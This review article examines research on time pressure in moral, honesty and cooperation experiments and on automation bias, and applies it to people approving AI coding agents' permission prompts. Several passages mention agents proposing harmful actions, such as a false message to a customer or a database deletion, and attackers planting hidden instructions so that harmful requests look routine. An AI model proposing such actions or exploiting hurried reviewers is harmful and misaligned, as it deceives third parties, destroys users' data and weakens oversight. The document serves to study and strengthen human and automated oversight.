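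The results by type of study give little support to Greene's model. Thirty-three of the 109 effects came from time limits or forced delays alone, and their average was not significantly different from zero. Studies that combined several methods, which should influence people's thinking most strongly, averaged −0.09. The average was 0.03 in studies where all the dilemmas were personal, although the model predicts its largest effects there. The effect was clearest among students and among Europeans, at 0.15 in both groups. No version of the theory predicts this, but it may help explain the early results from Suter and Hertwig, whose participants were students in Basel.

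An average can also hide real differences, and the studies' results varied much more than chance would produce. rmrahal (2025), who co-wrote the 2025 meta-analysis, summed up its result as "It's complicated." Haste may well matter for some people or some dilemmas, but nobody has reliably shown which ones, and the evidence for the most obvious candidate, personal dilemmas, has not held up.

Haste probably shifts moral judgments by a few percentage points, if at all, and other influences on the same kind of judgment are much larger. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) found that rewording a moral question to stress gains or losses shifted judgments by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correction for publication bias. A meta-analysis of 101 studies found a difference of 0.87 standard deviations between judgments of killing someone as a means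 and killing them as a side effect.

### Following a rule or just doing nothing?

In the standard dilemma, following the rule and doing nothing are the same choice. A person who says "no" to pushing the stranger may care about the rule against killing, care little about the five workers, or generally prefer not to get involved. The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, separates these possibilities into sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and preference for inaction (I).

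The model treats an answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, a person chooses whatever has the better consequences. If consequences don't settle the matter, the person follows the moral norm with probability N. If that doesn't settle it either, the person does nothing with probability I and acts otherwise. In a standard sacrificial dilemma, the probability of approving the action is therefore

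`P = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)`

Researchers can't work out three unknown quantities from one such probability, so they write each dilemma in four versions. In two versions a norm forbids the action, and in the other two a norm requires it. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

The table shows why the extra versions are necessary. It starts from invented values (C = 0.3, N = 0.4, I = 0.5) and covers three ways haste could change a person's judgment. Each cell gives the probability that the person approves the action.

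| Effect of haste | Forbidden, more good | Forbidden, more harm | Required, more good | Required, more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 21% | 79% | 49% |
| Stronger preference for inaction (I = 0.7) | 43% | 13% | 71% | 41% |
| More attention to norms (N = 0.64) | 43% | 13% | 87% | 57% |
| Less attention to consequences (C = 0.18) | 43% | 25% | 75% | 57% |

The "forbidden, more good" column is the ordinary dilemma, and all three changes lower approval there from 51% to 43%. An experimenter who used only that version would attribute each drop to stronger rule-keeping, which is the correct explanation for only one of the three changes. The other versions distinguish between them. If hurried people prefer to do nothing, for example, they should also become less willing to take actions that a norm requires.

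An older method, process dissociation, measures concern for consequences separately from concern for rules but doesn't measure a preference for inaction. The 68-study meta-analysis pooled 12 studies that allowed this analysis, with 2,577 participants. Even with the two concerns separated, the effect of reflection was small and uncertain. Reflection raised the weight people gave to consequences by 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.23.

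Kroneisen and Steghaus (2021), in *The influence of decision time on sensitivity for consequences, moral norms*, used the CNI model to study decision time in two experiments, both among those 12 studies. In one, 199 people answered either under time pressure or after a delay. In the other, 168 people were told either to answer quickly or to take their time, but the instructions did not reliably change how long they took, so that experiment can't tell us much about haste.

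The CNI model works only if participants agree with the researchers about what the norm is and which outcome is better. A participant who reads the story differently will look indifferent to norms or unusually inclined toward inaction, even if they are neither. Baron and Goodwin challenged the model in 2020, partly on similar grounds, and Gawronski and colleagues defended its validity in a reply. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer have since built on it with their Conflict model, and they use an argument task to find out which moral views participants hold on reflection. This seems sensible because it measures participants' views instead of assuming them.

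Some findings even suggest that reflection favors rules. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms and left the other two quantities unchanged. In experiments on breaches of written rules, people under time pressure departed further from a rule's literal wording than people who had to wait. A written regulation differs from a rule against killing, but these experiments don't support the expectation that a hurried approver will fall back on the letter of an instruction.

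### Did hurried people understand the story?

Short time limits may change answers simply because people haven't had time to understand the dilemma. Tinghög and colleagues set a 35-second limit that appears to have included reading time. Students in Suter and Hertwig's study needed about 27 seconds to read similar dilemmas. At that pace, people would have had about eight seconds to decide, and slow readers may have had none.

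Random guessing can't explain the results. If poor understanding made people guess, their answers would move toward 50%. That could account for the footbridge result alone, where approval rose from 15% to 25%, as it would if about 29% of hurried participants had answered at random. But the same amount of guessing would have lowered approval in the switch dilemma from 59% to about 56%, and approval there rose to 66%.

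Misunderstanding may not be random, however. Someone who skims the footbridge story may notice that five lives are weighed against one but miss that saving the five means pushing a man to his death. This would raise approval of pushing and could hide a real shift toward the rule. The null result from Tinghög and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence against Greene than its sample size suggests. A much smaller experiment gave 25 people eight seconds to read and answer each dilemma and compared them with 28 people who had no time limit. It also found no difference in their choices, but the groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect.

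The objection applies less to the experiments that found what Greene predicted. Suter and Hertwig gave people separate time to read, as did Cummins and Cummins, so confusion about the story is unlikely to have caused their results. However, in the 68-study meta-analysis, studies that relied on instructions and similar prompts also showed no significant effect on average, and telling people to think carefully doesn't reduce their reading time. This counts against a possible defense of the dual-process model, that studies with rushed reading have diluted a genuine effect.

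About half of the effects in that meta-analysis came from studies that checked whether their manipulation had worked, most often by comparing response times. Such a check can show that people answered faster, but not that they understood the question. A better experiment would start the timer only after every participant had finished reading the dilemma and stated who would die and how.

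## Does rushing make people less honest or cooperative, and does this carry over to approvers?

Nobody gains or loses anything by how they answer a trolley dilemma, but researchers have also tested haste in games played for real money, in which people can lie for profit, share with strangers or pay to punish someone who doesn't share. Approvers can face similar temptations, such as when an agent proposes falsely telling a customer that a late parcel has shipped and approving the message would spare the user an awkward conversation.

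### Lying for money

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had students roll a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top, so that only they could see the result. Students rolled at least three times and reported the first roll. The researchers picked some students and paid them about $2.50 for each point they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5. Students with no time limit reported 3.87 on average, and students with 20 seconds reported 4.56.

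In a second experiment, students rolled only once, so they couldn't use a higher number on a later roll as an excuse to lie. Those with no time limit reported 3.42 on average and showed no sign of lying, while those given eight seconds reported 4.38. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people lie for gain automatically, and hold back only when they have time to think and no excuse for lying.

Each experiment included only 72 people, and both results were only just statistically significant. In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020) repeated the second experiment with 428 people, after registering their plan in advance. They found that time pressure did not increase cheating. The data were 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. Unlike the original, this replication tested people in large groups, so the team ran another with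 297 people in small groups and again found no increase.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Does the truth come naturally?*, Capraro (2017) found that time pressure made people more honest in games where they could profit by misreporting private information. In *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) challenged the original finding with a version that used an eight-sided die and repeated decisions. Shalvi and colleagues replied in *Honesty requires time—a reply to Foerster et al.* that people in that version lied only at the beginning of the session, when the task most resembled a single decision. They also acknowledged that people's immediate response may be honest in some settings.

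### Does it matter who gets hurt?

The findings may conflict because the effect of haste depends on who loses from the lie. Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, combined experiments that pushed people toward intuition, by time pressure or other means. Their data on how many people lied covered 12,711 participants. When the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, promoting intuition led more people to lie (log odds ratio 0.38). For example, if 25% of people lied after reflection, about 33% would lie on intuition. When the victim was concrete, such as another participant, promoting intuition had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues suggest that an instinctive concern for other people cancels out instinctive selfishness.

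The evidence for this explanation has several weaknesses. The studies were unevenly divided between the two kinds of victim, and their results varied widely. Finding a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other doesn't establish that the two groups differ. Some of the studies also relied on tiring people out beforehand or priming them with words, methods that have held up poorly in replications.

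Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the explanation with time pressure alone in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*. They had 764 people in China roll virtual dice on their phones. Half had 13 seconds to roll three times and report the first result, and the rest had no time limit. In the concrete condition, participants believed they were sharing a fixed pot with another player, who would get less if the participant claimed more. In the abstract condition, they played only for themselves. The table shows the proportion who cheated.

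| Victim | 13-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 23% | 20% |
| Concrete | 31% | 29% |

Time pressure did not significantly affect cheating with either victim. People cheated more when the victim was another player, contrary to the theory. Cheng and colleagues think the shared pot may have made the task feel like a contest in which trying to win seemed fair.

The experiment was the most direct test of the abstract-victim effect, and it didn't find the effect but wasn't precise enough to rule it out. With an abstract victim, the odds of cheating were 1.17 times as high under time pressure (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.90). The estimate from Köbis and colleagues, converted to the same scale, is 1.46, well within that range. The time pressure was also mild, since people with no limit took only 14 seconds on average and the hurried group took 10.

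### Sharing, and the problem of people who miss the deadline

Research on cooperation has encountered a statistical problem that matters for any experiment with a time limit. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) used several games to test whether people cooperate by instinct. In one, four strangers each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes all their money, but each person gets back only 50 cents for every dollar they put in.

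Rand and colleagues had people play a one-time game with strangers, telling some to decide within ten seconds how much to contribute and others to wait at least ten seconds. The hurried group contributed more, by about 15% of the maximum. The proposed explanation is that people cooperate by habit because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and they notice only on reflection that selfishness earns more in this kind of game.

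But that comparison left out everyone who had missed the time limit. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Among people who kept to the time limits, the hurried group again gave more, by 10.4 percentage points. When the researchers counted everyone, the hurried group gave 0.4 points less. Two thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the group told to wait had answered too early.

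Excluding participants who miss the deadline can create a difference where none exists. Suppose haste has no effect on anyone, but people who naturally decide fast are also more generous. A third of people decide within ten seconds and give 60% of their money on average. The rest take longer and give 45%. Random assignment puts the same mix of people in the hurried and unhurried groups, so both give 50% on average. If a researcher then drops everyone who missed the ten-second deadline, the hurried group loses its slower, less generous people and its average rises to 60%, while the other group's stays at 50%.

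| People counted | Hurried group gives | Delayed group gives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The numbers are invented, but earlier studies found that people who decided faster tended to be more cooperative. Excluding participants based on their speed therefore makes randomly assigned groups no longer comparable.

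Rand has defended leaving these people out, arguing that someone who ignores a deadline hasn't experienced time pressure and so dilutes a real effect. That worry is reasonable, and Bouwmeester and colleagues acknowledge that counting everyone can understate an effect. But if haste had raised contributions by 10 points among the third of people who met the deadline, the average for the whole hurried group should still have risen by about 3.5 points.

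A better solution is to get nearly everyone to meet the deadline. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let participants practice with the on-screen slider and withheld game earnings from those who missed the time limit. About 90% of the hurried group complied. With the short instructions that Rand and colleagues had used, hurried people gave 7.4 percentage points more with latecomers included and 7.1 points more without them. This is the best evidence for instinctive cooperation, but it is not strong. The confidence interval for the average difference just includes zero, although another test found the difference significant. With longer instructions the effect disappeared, and with an interactive calculator it was smaller and not significant.

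A later meta-analysis of 82 experiments that included all participants found that promoting intuition raised contributions by 2.2 percentage points. Six of those experiments had told people to rely on emotion over reason, and without them the increase was about one point and no longer statistically significant. On average, rushing people probably has close to zero effect on cooperation.

The same problem could affect the experiments on lying. Shalvi and colleagues excluded people who reported too late, but only four in the first experiment. Even if those four had reported an honest average of 3.5, the hurried group's mean would have fallen only from 4.56 to about 4.45. Cheng and colleagues lost about a third of the 1,151 people they recruited, mostly because of missing data or unfinished tasks. If the time limit caused some of those losses, they could have biased the comparison in either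 direction.

The effect may also depend on when the time limit starts. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* and its replications let people read the instructions at their own pace and timed only the choice. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* put the time limit on the instruction screen, and extreme time pressure then made people less cooperative. This set-up is closer to an approval gate, where the approver also has to read and decide at the same time. But people who are rushed through the instructions may not understand the game, so their choices may reflect confusion as much as selfishness.

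In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2019) reviewed experiments on cooperation, honesty, altruism, fairness and moral rules, and concluded that intuition favors self-preservation. On his account, people acting on intuition avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, especially if they might get hurt themselves, and dislike ending up with less than others. This is more plausible than a general instinct for good or bad behavior, but it gives little guidance about approvers, who usually face no danger and have nobody to compare themselves with.

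### Paying to punish

Experiments on punishment are more relevant to approvers, because players in these games accept a small loss to punish someone else's bad behavior. An approver who refuses a harmful action also accepts a loss, such as a delay or an unfinished task.

In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had people play 20 rounds of a game without knowing that their partners were computer programs. In each round, a player chose whether to cooperate, learned what the partner had done, and could then spend up to 5 cents to take up to 50 cents from the partner. Half of the partners cooperated. The researchers used a statistical model to separate moral punishment, in which a cooperative player punishes a partner who took advantage of them, from punishment given regardless of what either player had done.

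The first experiment compared 104 people who had five seconds per decision with 102 who had unlimited time and instructions to think carefully. Time pressure reduced moral punishment, but it increased indiscriminate punishment and the punishment of cooperative partners by players who had been selfish. Hurried people's punishments therefore depended less on whether the partner deserved them.

In the second experiment, with 508 people, half had to wait 30 seconds before deciding on punishment and were told to use the time to think. They punished selfish partners more often than the other half did, even when they had been selfish themselves. The wait did not reduce indiscriminate punishment, so the effect of more time was not simply the opposite of the effect of less time. In the third experiment, everyone had a pause, and people told to think about their own interest used less moral punishment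 than people told to think about fairness.

These results don't depend on excluding slow people, because anyone who missed the deadline repeated the trial, and 84% never missed it when deciding on punishment. But the effects were small, and the first experiment combined a time limit with different instructions. Results also conflict across studies of a related game, in which people can reject an unfair offer at their own expense. Even so, the third experiment is a useful warning about making approvers wait before answering, because they may spend the time thinking about the customers an action would affect, or about how late the work is.

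### How an approval gate differs

In the lying and sharing games, players choose their own actions and keep the gains, whereas an approver judges an action that an agent has proposed. If the agent has written a misleading message, the approver only has to let it through. The approver may feel less responsible for a lie they didn't think of, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking it, may add to the temptation to approve. How much approvers gain also varies. A user benefits when their own task gets done, but an employee who handles other people's requests may gain only a shorter queue.

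Approvers make repeated decisions, whereas Shalvi's students reported a single die roll. The dispute with Foerster and colleagues suggests that a result from one decision may not hold for a whole session. Isler and colleagues also cite evidence that experience with cooperation games weakens the effect of haste. The punishment experiments, with 20 rounds, are closer to an approver's work, but an agent can produce hundreds of prompts in one session.

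*Most requests are harmless.* Every round of the pot game offers a chance to be selfish, and half of the partners in the punishment game behaved badly. An approver, by contrast, may see 199 harmless requests for every harmful one. When a harmful request does arrive, the approver's expectation that it will be harmless may affect the decision more than any moral instinct.

*The victim is often out of sight.* A request to delete a database doesn't name the customers whose bookings will disappear. This resembles the abstract-victim condition, but people who lied about a die roll knew they were taking money they hadn't earned, while an approver who doesn't realize the command affects customers isn't choosing to harm them.

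Approvers seldom face a dilemma. In the games, a person's own interest conflicts with someone else's, and in sacrificial dilemmas, one life is weighed against several. But many harmful proposals from agents are bad for everybody, including the user. PocketOS, for example, gained nothing from the deletion of its database. In such cases the approver needs to notice what the command does, and the right answer is then obvious.

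### What is likely to carry over

Because of these differences, we can't confidently predict that hurried approvers will become more selfish or more generous. Either prediction would be doubtful anyway, because researchers disagree about which effect time pressure has in the games themselves. Warner, Fortin and Melkonian (2022), in *When Are We More Ethical?*, reviewed research on ethical decisions and found that whether intuition or reflection led to better conduct depended on the person, the situation, the social setting and physical state.

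The effect of haste on accuracy should carry over to approvers better, because it doesn't depend on what they want. Someone who has read only half of a command can miss a deletion, however selfish or kind they are. The first punishment experiment is consistent with this. If hurried approvers behaved like its participants, they would refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, as the drift-diffusion model also predicts for an approver with no prior expectation. When most requests are harmless, though, approvers may come to expect safety and rarely refuse needlessly, so their resemblance to the participants could be hard to see in practice.

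The abstract-victim effect could plausibly apply to a smaller group of requests that benefit the user but harm people who don't appear on the screen. Examples include a misleading advertisement, an inflated expense claim or an email to thousands of people who never signed up. A hurried approver might think less about these people than about a named customer. But Köbis and colleagues' evidence came from lying games, and Cheng and colleagues found no clear sign of the effect even in those games.

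Exclusions can bias approval data too. Suppose a company limits some approvers to ten seconds per request, cancels any request that lapses, and calculates accuracy only from the requests they answered. The hurried approvers will have answered mainly the easy requests, so the time limit will look less harmful than it was. The company should count every request it assigned, including those that lapsed. Comparing fast and slow answers in an ordinary approval log has a similar flaw, because easy requests get faster answers.

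None of these experiments on lying, sharing and punishment involved an approval gate. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues had one, and some of the proposed actions broke a user's instructions about sharing data. But it varied the prompts rather than the time limit, and it tested only whether people would notice a violation, not whether they would approve one that benefited them. To test moral choices at a gate, researchers could give approvers a long run of mostly harmless requests and include a few that would earn the approver a bonus at someone else's expense. They could randomly vary the time limit and whether the prompt named the person who would lose. Afterwards, they would need to ask approvers what they thought each action would do, to distinguish those who accepted the harm from those who never saw it.

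## How does time pressure affect people who are shown a machine's recommendation?

In most of the experiments described so far, people answered without a machine's suggestion. An approver always has one, because the agent has already chosen the action. Following that suggestion without checking it is an example of automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish two errors that can result. A commission error means acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a user approves deleting the remote branches because the agent proposed it. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a user assumes a package is safe because the request to install it came with no warning.

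Wrong suggestions affect trained people too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of medical decision software in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%.

### Why approving is the easy answer

An agent's request works as advice, because it implies that the action will help complete the task. It also makes approval the default, the answer that takes the least effort. In a typical experiment, agreeing and disagreeing with the machine each take one button press. At an approval gate, one click runs the command the agent has already written, while someone who refuses may have to explain what was wrong or find another way to do the task.

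People can treat a machine's suggestion as one piece of evidence or let it trigger their response. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used a computational model to study how much people did each when looking for aircraft on conflicting paths. People with a decision aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. An approval gate seems likely to encourage people to let the suggestion trigger their response, since the button to approve it is already there.

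Agents built on language models can also explain their proposals, which may lead people to accept more bad ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when the predictions came with explanations, and much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions.

### When the advice comes first

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, and an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but reversed its correct prediction in 8 of the 36 cases. They chose cases that participants should have been able to judge for themselves.

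People rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about seven of those 28 predictions were also wrong. More time apparently helped people reject a bad prediction only when they knew enough to recognize it as bad.

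*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It scored 70%, with half credit for second-best answers. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with no timer and some with a clock that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. When the clock ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

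The table shows how the timer changed the results. "Followed poor advice" means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came first, the timer made people much more likely to follow poor advice. An earlier experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, found no significant increase, possibly because people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly without it. If approvers do the same, those who rush through a busy morning could keep rushing in a quiet afternoon.

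The task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft) is closer to an approval gate, because participants had to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They detected fewer of the wrong recommendations with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

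### Does hurry increase reliance on good advice too?

These results could mean that hurried people rely more on the machine in general, or only that they get worse at spotting its mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues studied reliance on all advice, good and bad. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, while shown an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

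Researchers often measure reliance on numerical advice by how far it moves a person's estimate:

`weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)`

An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On a closely related scale from 0 to 1, the experts' average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Wrong advice turned a correct judgment into an incorrect one in 7% of cases, with or without the countdown. But with the countdown, the final estimates in those cases were further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19.

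There were only 19 such cases in each condition, so the difference in size is uncertain. The rise in reliance may also partly reflect inconsistency, because the two estimates came two weeks apart. If experts are less consistent when hurried, some of the change between their estimates would look like a response to the AI.

Programmers also seem to hand more work to AI when time is short. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers estimated that AI saved developers with one hour 45% of the steps they would have needed without it, compared with 31% for those with four hours. Developers on the shorter deadline also reused the AI's output directly more often.

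This result supports a general increase in reliance, though Padmakumar and colleagues were mainly testing their new measure. They chose time pressure because they expected it to raise reliance, and two older measures showed no significant difference. It is also reasonable to delegate more when given an hour to build an application. But people who delegated more tended to understand the finished code less well, which would matter if they later had to approve changes to it.

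Swaroop and colleagues' results also suggest that time pressure makes people agree with the machine more in general. The timer lowered accuracy by 15 points for unaided people but by only 3 for people who saw advice first, so those people must have taken more of their right answers from the advice, as well as more of their wrong ones. Rastogi and colleagues found no increase in agreement on ordinary cases, but people already agreed with about 90% of those predictions, so agreement could not have risen much.

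Approvers have even less room to agree with the agent more often, because they already approve nearly all harmless requests. If time pressure makes them rely more on the agent, the extra approvals can only come from requests they would otherwise have refused, including the harmful ones.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Time pressure can also make people rely on a machine less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer spatial reasoning and counting questions alone, then see an AI's suggestion and give a final answer. They limited the time for each stage separately. People who had more time for the final answer were more likely to follow the AI. Limiting the time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks.

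This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, but *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) suggests that anchoring could explain both results. Hurried people may stay close to whichever answer came first, whether it was the machine's or their own.

Other experiments had partly similar results. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), people screened luggage X-rays in 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. The shorter limit hurt performance both with and without the aid when the advice came before people inspected the image, but only without the aid when the advice came afterward. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, people under the timer followed poor advice less often if they answered before seeing the advice than if they saw it first. But they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored about the same overall.

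The order of advice and judgment doesn't always matter. In a deepfake detection task described in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, people did equally well whether the advice came during their judgment or after it. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, concluded that the best order depends on the context.

An approver can have a view of what a task should involve before seeing the agent's command, though not of the command itself. Someone who asked for a one-word change to one file already has a standard for judging a command that touches other files. A colleague who only handles the approval queue has no such standard and will probably start from the agent's proposal.

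### More time doesn't undo the anchor

In a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, 479 people could see three useful facts that the AI lacked. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone for 25 seconds were right 62% of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds but also saw the AI's wrong prediction were right only 37.5% of the time. Telling people that the AI's confidence was low raised this only to 44%.

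People who choose to take longer may not resist bad advice either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated longer but also tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. This was only a trend, but it is a reason not to treat a long decision time as proof of independent judgment.

### Moral decisions with a machine's advice

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. In the moral cases, attacking would eliminate enemies but could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allies. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds, and in some rounds an AI made a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario.

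The researchers expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but they reported that neither the time limit nor the AI affected how often people attacked. Attack rates alone can't show whether people followed wrong advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, people's average rating of how responsible they felt fell from 75 to 69 when the AI gave advice, and from 73 to 71 when the limit was 4 seconds instead of 15. Both changes are small, but if approvers react the same way, the agent's part in the decision may weaken their sense of responsibility more than time pressure does.

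### How much people differ

Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they followed the AI's poor advice. People who often followed it in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without the timer. The less reliant half outscored both the AI alone and people working without it. Under the timer, the more reliant half outscored unaided people but did no better than the AI alone.

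Some of that gap follows from how the groups were defined, since following poor advice lowers a person's score. But the gap largely remained when the researchers grouped people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. Personality questionnaires did little to predict who would rely too much on the AI. On hard puzzles under the timer, the more reliant people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The less reliant people did not clearly benefit from answering first.

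Expertise helps people resist wrong recommendations, though only slightly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for crowd workers. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology staff with more years of experience relied on the AI less. Staff who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an approver's confidence may partly come from the agent's proposal.

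### When following the machine is the better choice

Relying on a machine makes sense when it is more accurate than the person, which is more likely under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, hurried people scored 51% alone and 74% when they saw the AI's advice first. Copying the AI every time would have scored about 70%. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes people who replaced advice they knew was 85% accurate with answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time.

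Language models can help in longer tasks too. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay, as city council members, on whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water. With 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot for the first third of the task scored 3.80 on average, compared with 2.75 for people who never had one. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays, and people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people without it. The chatbot never misrepresented a document in the researchers' own tests, so the experiment shows how a reliable assistant helps people in a hurry.

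Rastogi and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a person and a machine together on a yes-or-no question:

`accuracy = c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − w)`

Here c is the share of recommendations that are right, r is how often the person follows a right one, and w is how often they follow a wrong one. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, and a hurried person rejects half of its wrong recommendations but also a tenth of its right ones. Out of 100 recommendations, they reject five wrong ones and nine right ones. Their final decisions are right 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), compared with 90% if they had followed every recommendation. Checking improves accuracy only if the person rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones.

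### Why this fails for rare, harmful proposals

Approvers can rarely meet that condition. Take the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 5 of them harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an approver who checks every proposal catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that each check takes 30 seconds and each wrongful refusal wastes five minutes.

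| | Approves everything | Checks every proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions let through (of 5) | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless actions refused (of 995) | 0 | 20 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 995 | 978 |
| Time spent on checks and needless refusals | 0 minutes | 600 minutes |

Checking takes 600 minutes and prevents three harmful actions, so it is worthwhile if a harmful action does more damage, on average, than losing 200 minutes of work. This is true even though the approver would be more accurate without reading. The PocketOS outage, for example, lasted 30 hours. Approving everything could still be the better policy if harmful proposals do little damage or are much rarer than they are here.

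An approver also learns less from an agent's recommendation than participants could learn from the advice in most of these experiments. Rastogi and colleagues' AI predicted that some students would pass and others would fail, so each prediction gave participants information about that student. An agent recommends approval every time it makes a request. If 995 of its 1,000 proposals are harmless, the approver can learn from that record how rare harmful proposals are. But the agent recommends approving all 1,000, so its recommendation is wrong for the five harmful ones and doesn't help the approver identify them.

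An automated reviewer can recommend refusal, so its verdicts may help a hurried approver tell good proposals from bad ones. The main danger would then be omission errors, because the approver may stop checking anything the reviewer doesn't flag.

An agent's long record of good proposals may not be a reliable guide to its next one when someone is attacking the agent. An attacker can choose when to plant hidden instructions, like those in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, and make the resulting request look like the ones the approver has learned to trust.

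## How carefully do people review the actions of real AI agents?

In the experiments on automation bias, people judged recommendations that researchers had prepared. In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of people approving a coding agent's requests, to explain why it was making auto mode, an automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

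Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts as they came up. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. This was a seeded test, meaning that a harmless imitation of a harmful proposal was placed among ordinary requests.

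The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
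| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column shows that people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, about 5%. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked. If people and the automated reviewer had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that the automated reviewer missed were apparently harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from the automated reviewer's 89.0% to 89.6%.

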